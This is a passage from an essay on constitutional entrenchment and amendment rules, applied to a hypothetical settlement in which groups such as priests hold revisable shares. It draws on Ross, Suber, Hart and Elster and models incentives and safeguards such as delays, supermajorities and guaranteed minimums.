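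He also points out that Article 79 does not list itself among the protected provisions, so Parliament could apparently repeal the eternity clause and then amend whatever it had protected. The philosopher Peter Suber discusses this kind of gap in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*. Drafters can try to close it with a sentence such as "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended". Most German lawyers think that Article 79(3) implicitly protects itself, since it would be nearly useless otherwise. But under Article 146, the Basic Law will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution, and lawyers disagree about whether the same limits would apply to that constitution.

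The legal philosopher Alf Ross saw a puzzle even in ordinary amendment rules. Suppose a constitution requires three-quarters of the states to approve any amendment, and three-quarters of them approve a new rule that requires only two-thirds. The new rule gets its authority from the old one but contradicts it, and Ross thought that a valid conclusion couldn't contradict the premise it came from. He proposed that there must be an unstated higher rule requiring people to follow the current amendment procedure until it is used to adopt a successor, and then to follow the successor.

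In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, Suber objects that Ross avoids the contradiction only by accepting one rule that nobody can ever change. The puzzle has caused little trouble in practice, since American states have changed their own amendment clauses and no court had struck down such a change by 1990. Suber looks for a solution in the theory of H. L. A. Hart, who held that the most basic legal rules depend on people accepting them. If people accept the new amendment rule, nobody has to derive it from the old one.

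Wording can't stop later generations from revising the rules on revision if they no longer accept them, but it can make this harder for a narrow majority. If changing the right to a review takes 80% of the votes, but changing the 80% rule takes only 51%, then 51% can remove the right by first lowering the threshold. The founders should set the same threshold for both changes. Canada goes further and requires unanimity to change its amendment procedure.

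Making the review rules completely unchangeable would be a mistake. If repeated hearings proved too risky, people would need to be able to change the procedure to add a safeguard such as the two-panel rule.

An old example also shows the danger. In a passage that Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Spinoza cites the laws of Persia, which even the king could not repeal, and refers to the Book of Daniel. In that story, officials trick King Darius into signing a decree that forbids prayer to anyone but him for thirty days. When Daniel breaks it, the king wants to save him, but even though the decree is temporary, he can't correct it in time and has to throw Daniel to the lions.

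The founders could therefore protect the purpose of review and leave the details open. Their charter might require that an independent panel always be able to hear new arguments and lift exclusions. Later generations could change the timetable, the size of the panel and the majority it needs.

### What revision does to bargains

If people can reverse an exclusion, they can probably reverse an inclusion too. They need this power to correct a wrongful inclusion, but it makes every share less secure. Suppose the priests receive land and have a 5% chance of losing it at each review. The chance that they still hold it after twenty reviews is

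0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The risk of losing the land affects what the priests do from the start. Suppose a project costs 50 and will be worth 100 if they still have the land when they finish it. They have a 51% chance of still holding the land after 13 reviews, so the project is worthwhile if it takes no longer than that. After 14 reviews the chance is below 50%, and the project is no longer worthwhile. The priests will therefore neglect slow projects, which may be the best use of a share in the long-term future.

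Lenders will worry as well. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* observes that governments can borrow at lower interest rates if they credibly bind themselves to repay. If the priests would default if they lost their land, a lender would need about 5.3% extra for each review during the loan. That is a heavy burden if reviews are yearly, but reviews every 20 years would add only about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

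The priests also have a reason to arm. If weapons cut the risk of losing the land at each review from 5% to 1%, their chance of keeping it through twenty reviews rises from 36% to 82%. The weapons are worth up to 46 to priests who value that outcome at 100. Their neighbours may arm in response, and the review will no longer be able to correct a wrongful inclusion. Hiding evidence takes fewer resources than arming, and priests who might lose everything if some of their children are unhappy will be tempted to keep those children away from the reviewers.

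Finally, the priests may refuse deals that would benefit everyone. Elster analyses cases in which one party must act first and rely on the other's promise. Suppose the neighbours ask the priests to disarm and promise to leave them alone. If the priests disarm and the neighbours keep the promise, each side gets 6. If the neighbours break it, they get 8 and the priests get 1. Because the neighbours would gain by breaking the promise, the priests stay armed, and each side gets 3 instead of the 6 they could have had.

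One remedy is for the neighbours to put a bond worth more than 2 in escrow, so that they do better by keeping their word. Elster also gives the example of a firm that may want its workers to believe it will lay people off by seniority, so that fewer of them quit, but in a crisis would rather dismiss the least productive. The firm can gain by letting the workers form a union strong enough to enforce the promise. The settlement's majority might likewise gain by giving small groups a court or ally that could hold the majority to its word.

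### Rules that make revision safer

The founders could combine four devices that existing constitutions already use in some form:

| Device | Existing model | What it helps against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier readmission than exclusion | Rights that legislators may extend but not restrict | Wrongful exclusion | Justified exclusions also become easier to lift |
| Delay between votes | Norway and Sweden | Short panics | Little protection against lasting hostility |
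| Consent from several bodies | Canada and Switzerland | One faction capturing one body | One body can block a needed correction |
| Guaranteed minimum share | Equal votes in the US Senate | Fear of losing everything | A mistaken grant can't be fully reversed |

Elster found constitutions in Romania and Hungary under which amendments could extend rights but never restrict them. The founders could similarly let a simple majority readmit a group but require two-thirds to exclude one. This rule suits the priests' case, where wrongful exclusion is the worse error, but it suits the ban on servitude poorly, because a simple majority could lift it. If each review had a 5% chance of mistakenly lifting the ban, the ban would have only a 36% chance of surviving twenty reviews.

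Easy readmission can even make reviewers more reluctant to readmit anyone, if they know they will need a two-thirds vote to reverse a mistake. They could start with a trial. The priests might receive a tenth of their share for thirty years, during which a simple majority could still end the arrangement. After that, excluding them again would require two-thirds.

Waldron suggests delays as a remedy for panics. In Norway, one parliament proposes an amendment and a later one adopts it, while in Sweden two successive parliaments must pass it. If the 5% risk to the priests comes entirely from panics, and panics at the two votes are independent, requiring two votes cuts the risk to 0.25% per review. The priests then have a 95% chance of surviving twenty reviews. But if half the risk comes from lasting hostility, which would win both votes, their chance is only about 60%. Several countries, including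 France and Finland, allow a larger majority to shorten the delay. The founders would want such an exception so that they could act quickly if they discovered serious harm to children.

Requiring several bodies to agree also helps when the hostility is lasting but confined to one place. Most constitutional amendments in Canada need approval from the federal parliament and two-thirds of the provinces, representing at least half the population. Switzerland's 1848 constitution required a majority of citizens and a majority of cantons. But each added body can also block a correction. Poland before 1791 was an extreme case, where a single member of parliament could veto a proposal.

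A guaranteed minimum most directly addresses the fear of losing everything. For example, no American state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. If reviewers could never take more than half of the priests' land, the priests could expect to keep about 68% of it after twenty reviews, and weapons would be worth only half as much to them. The guarantee should cover land and resources but not power over other people. With that limit, even the servitude group could safely have a guaranteed share.
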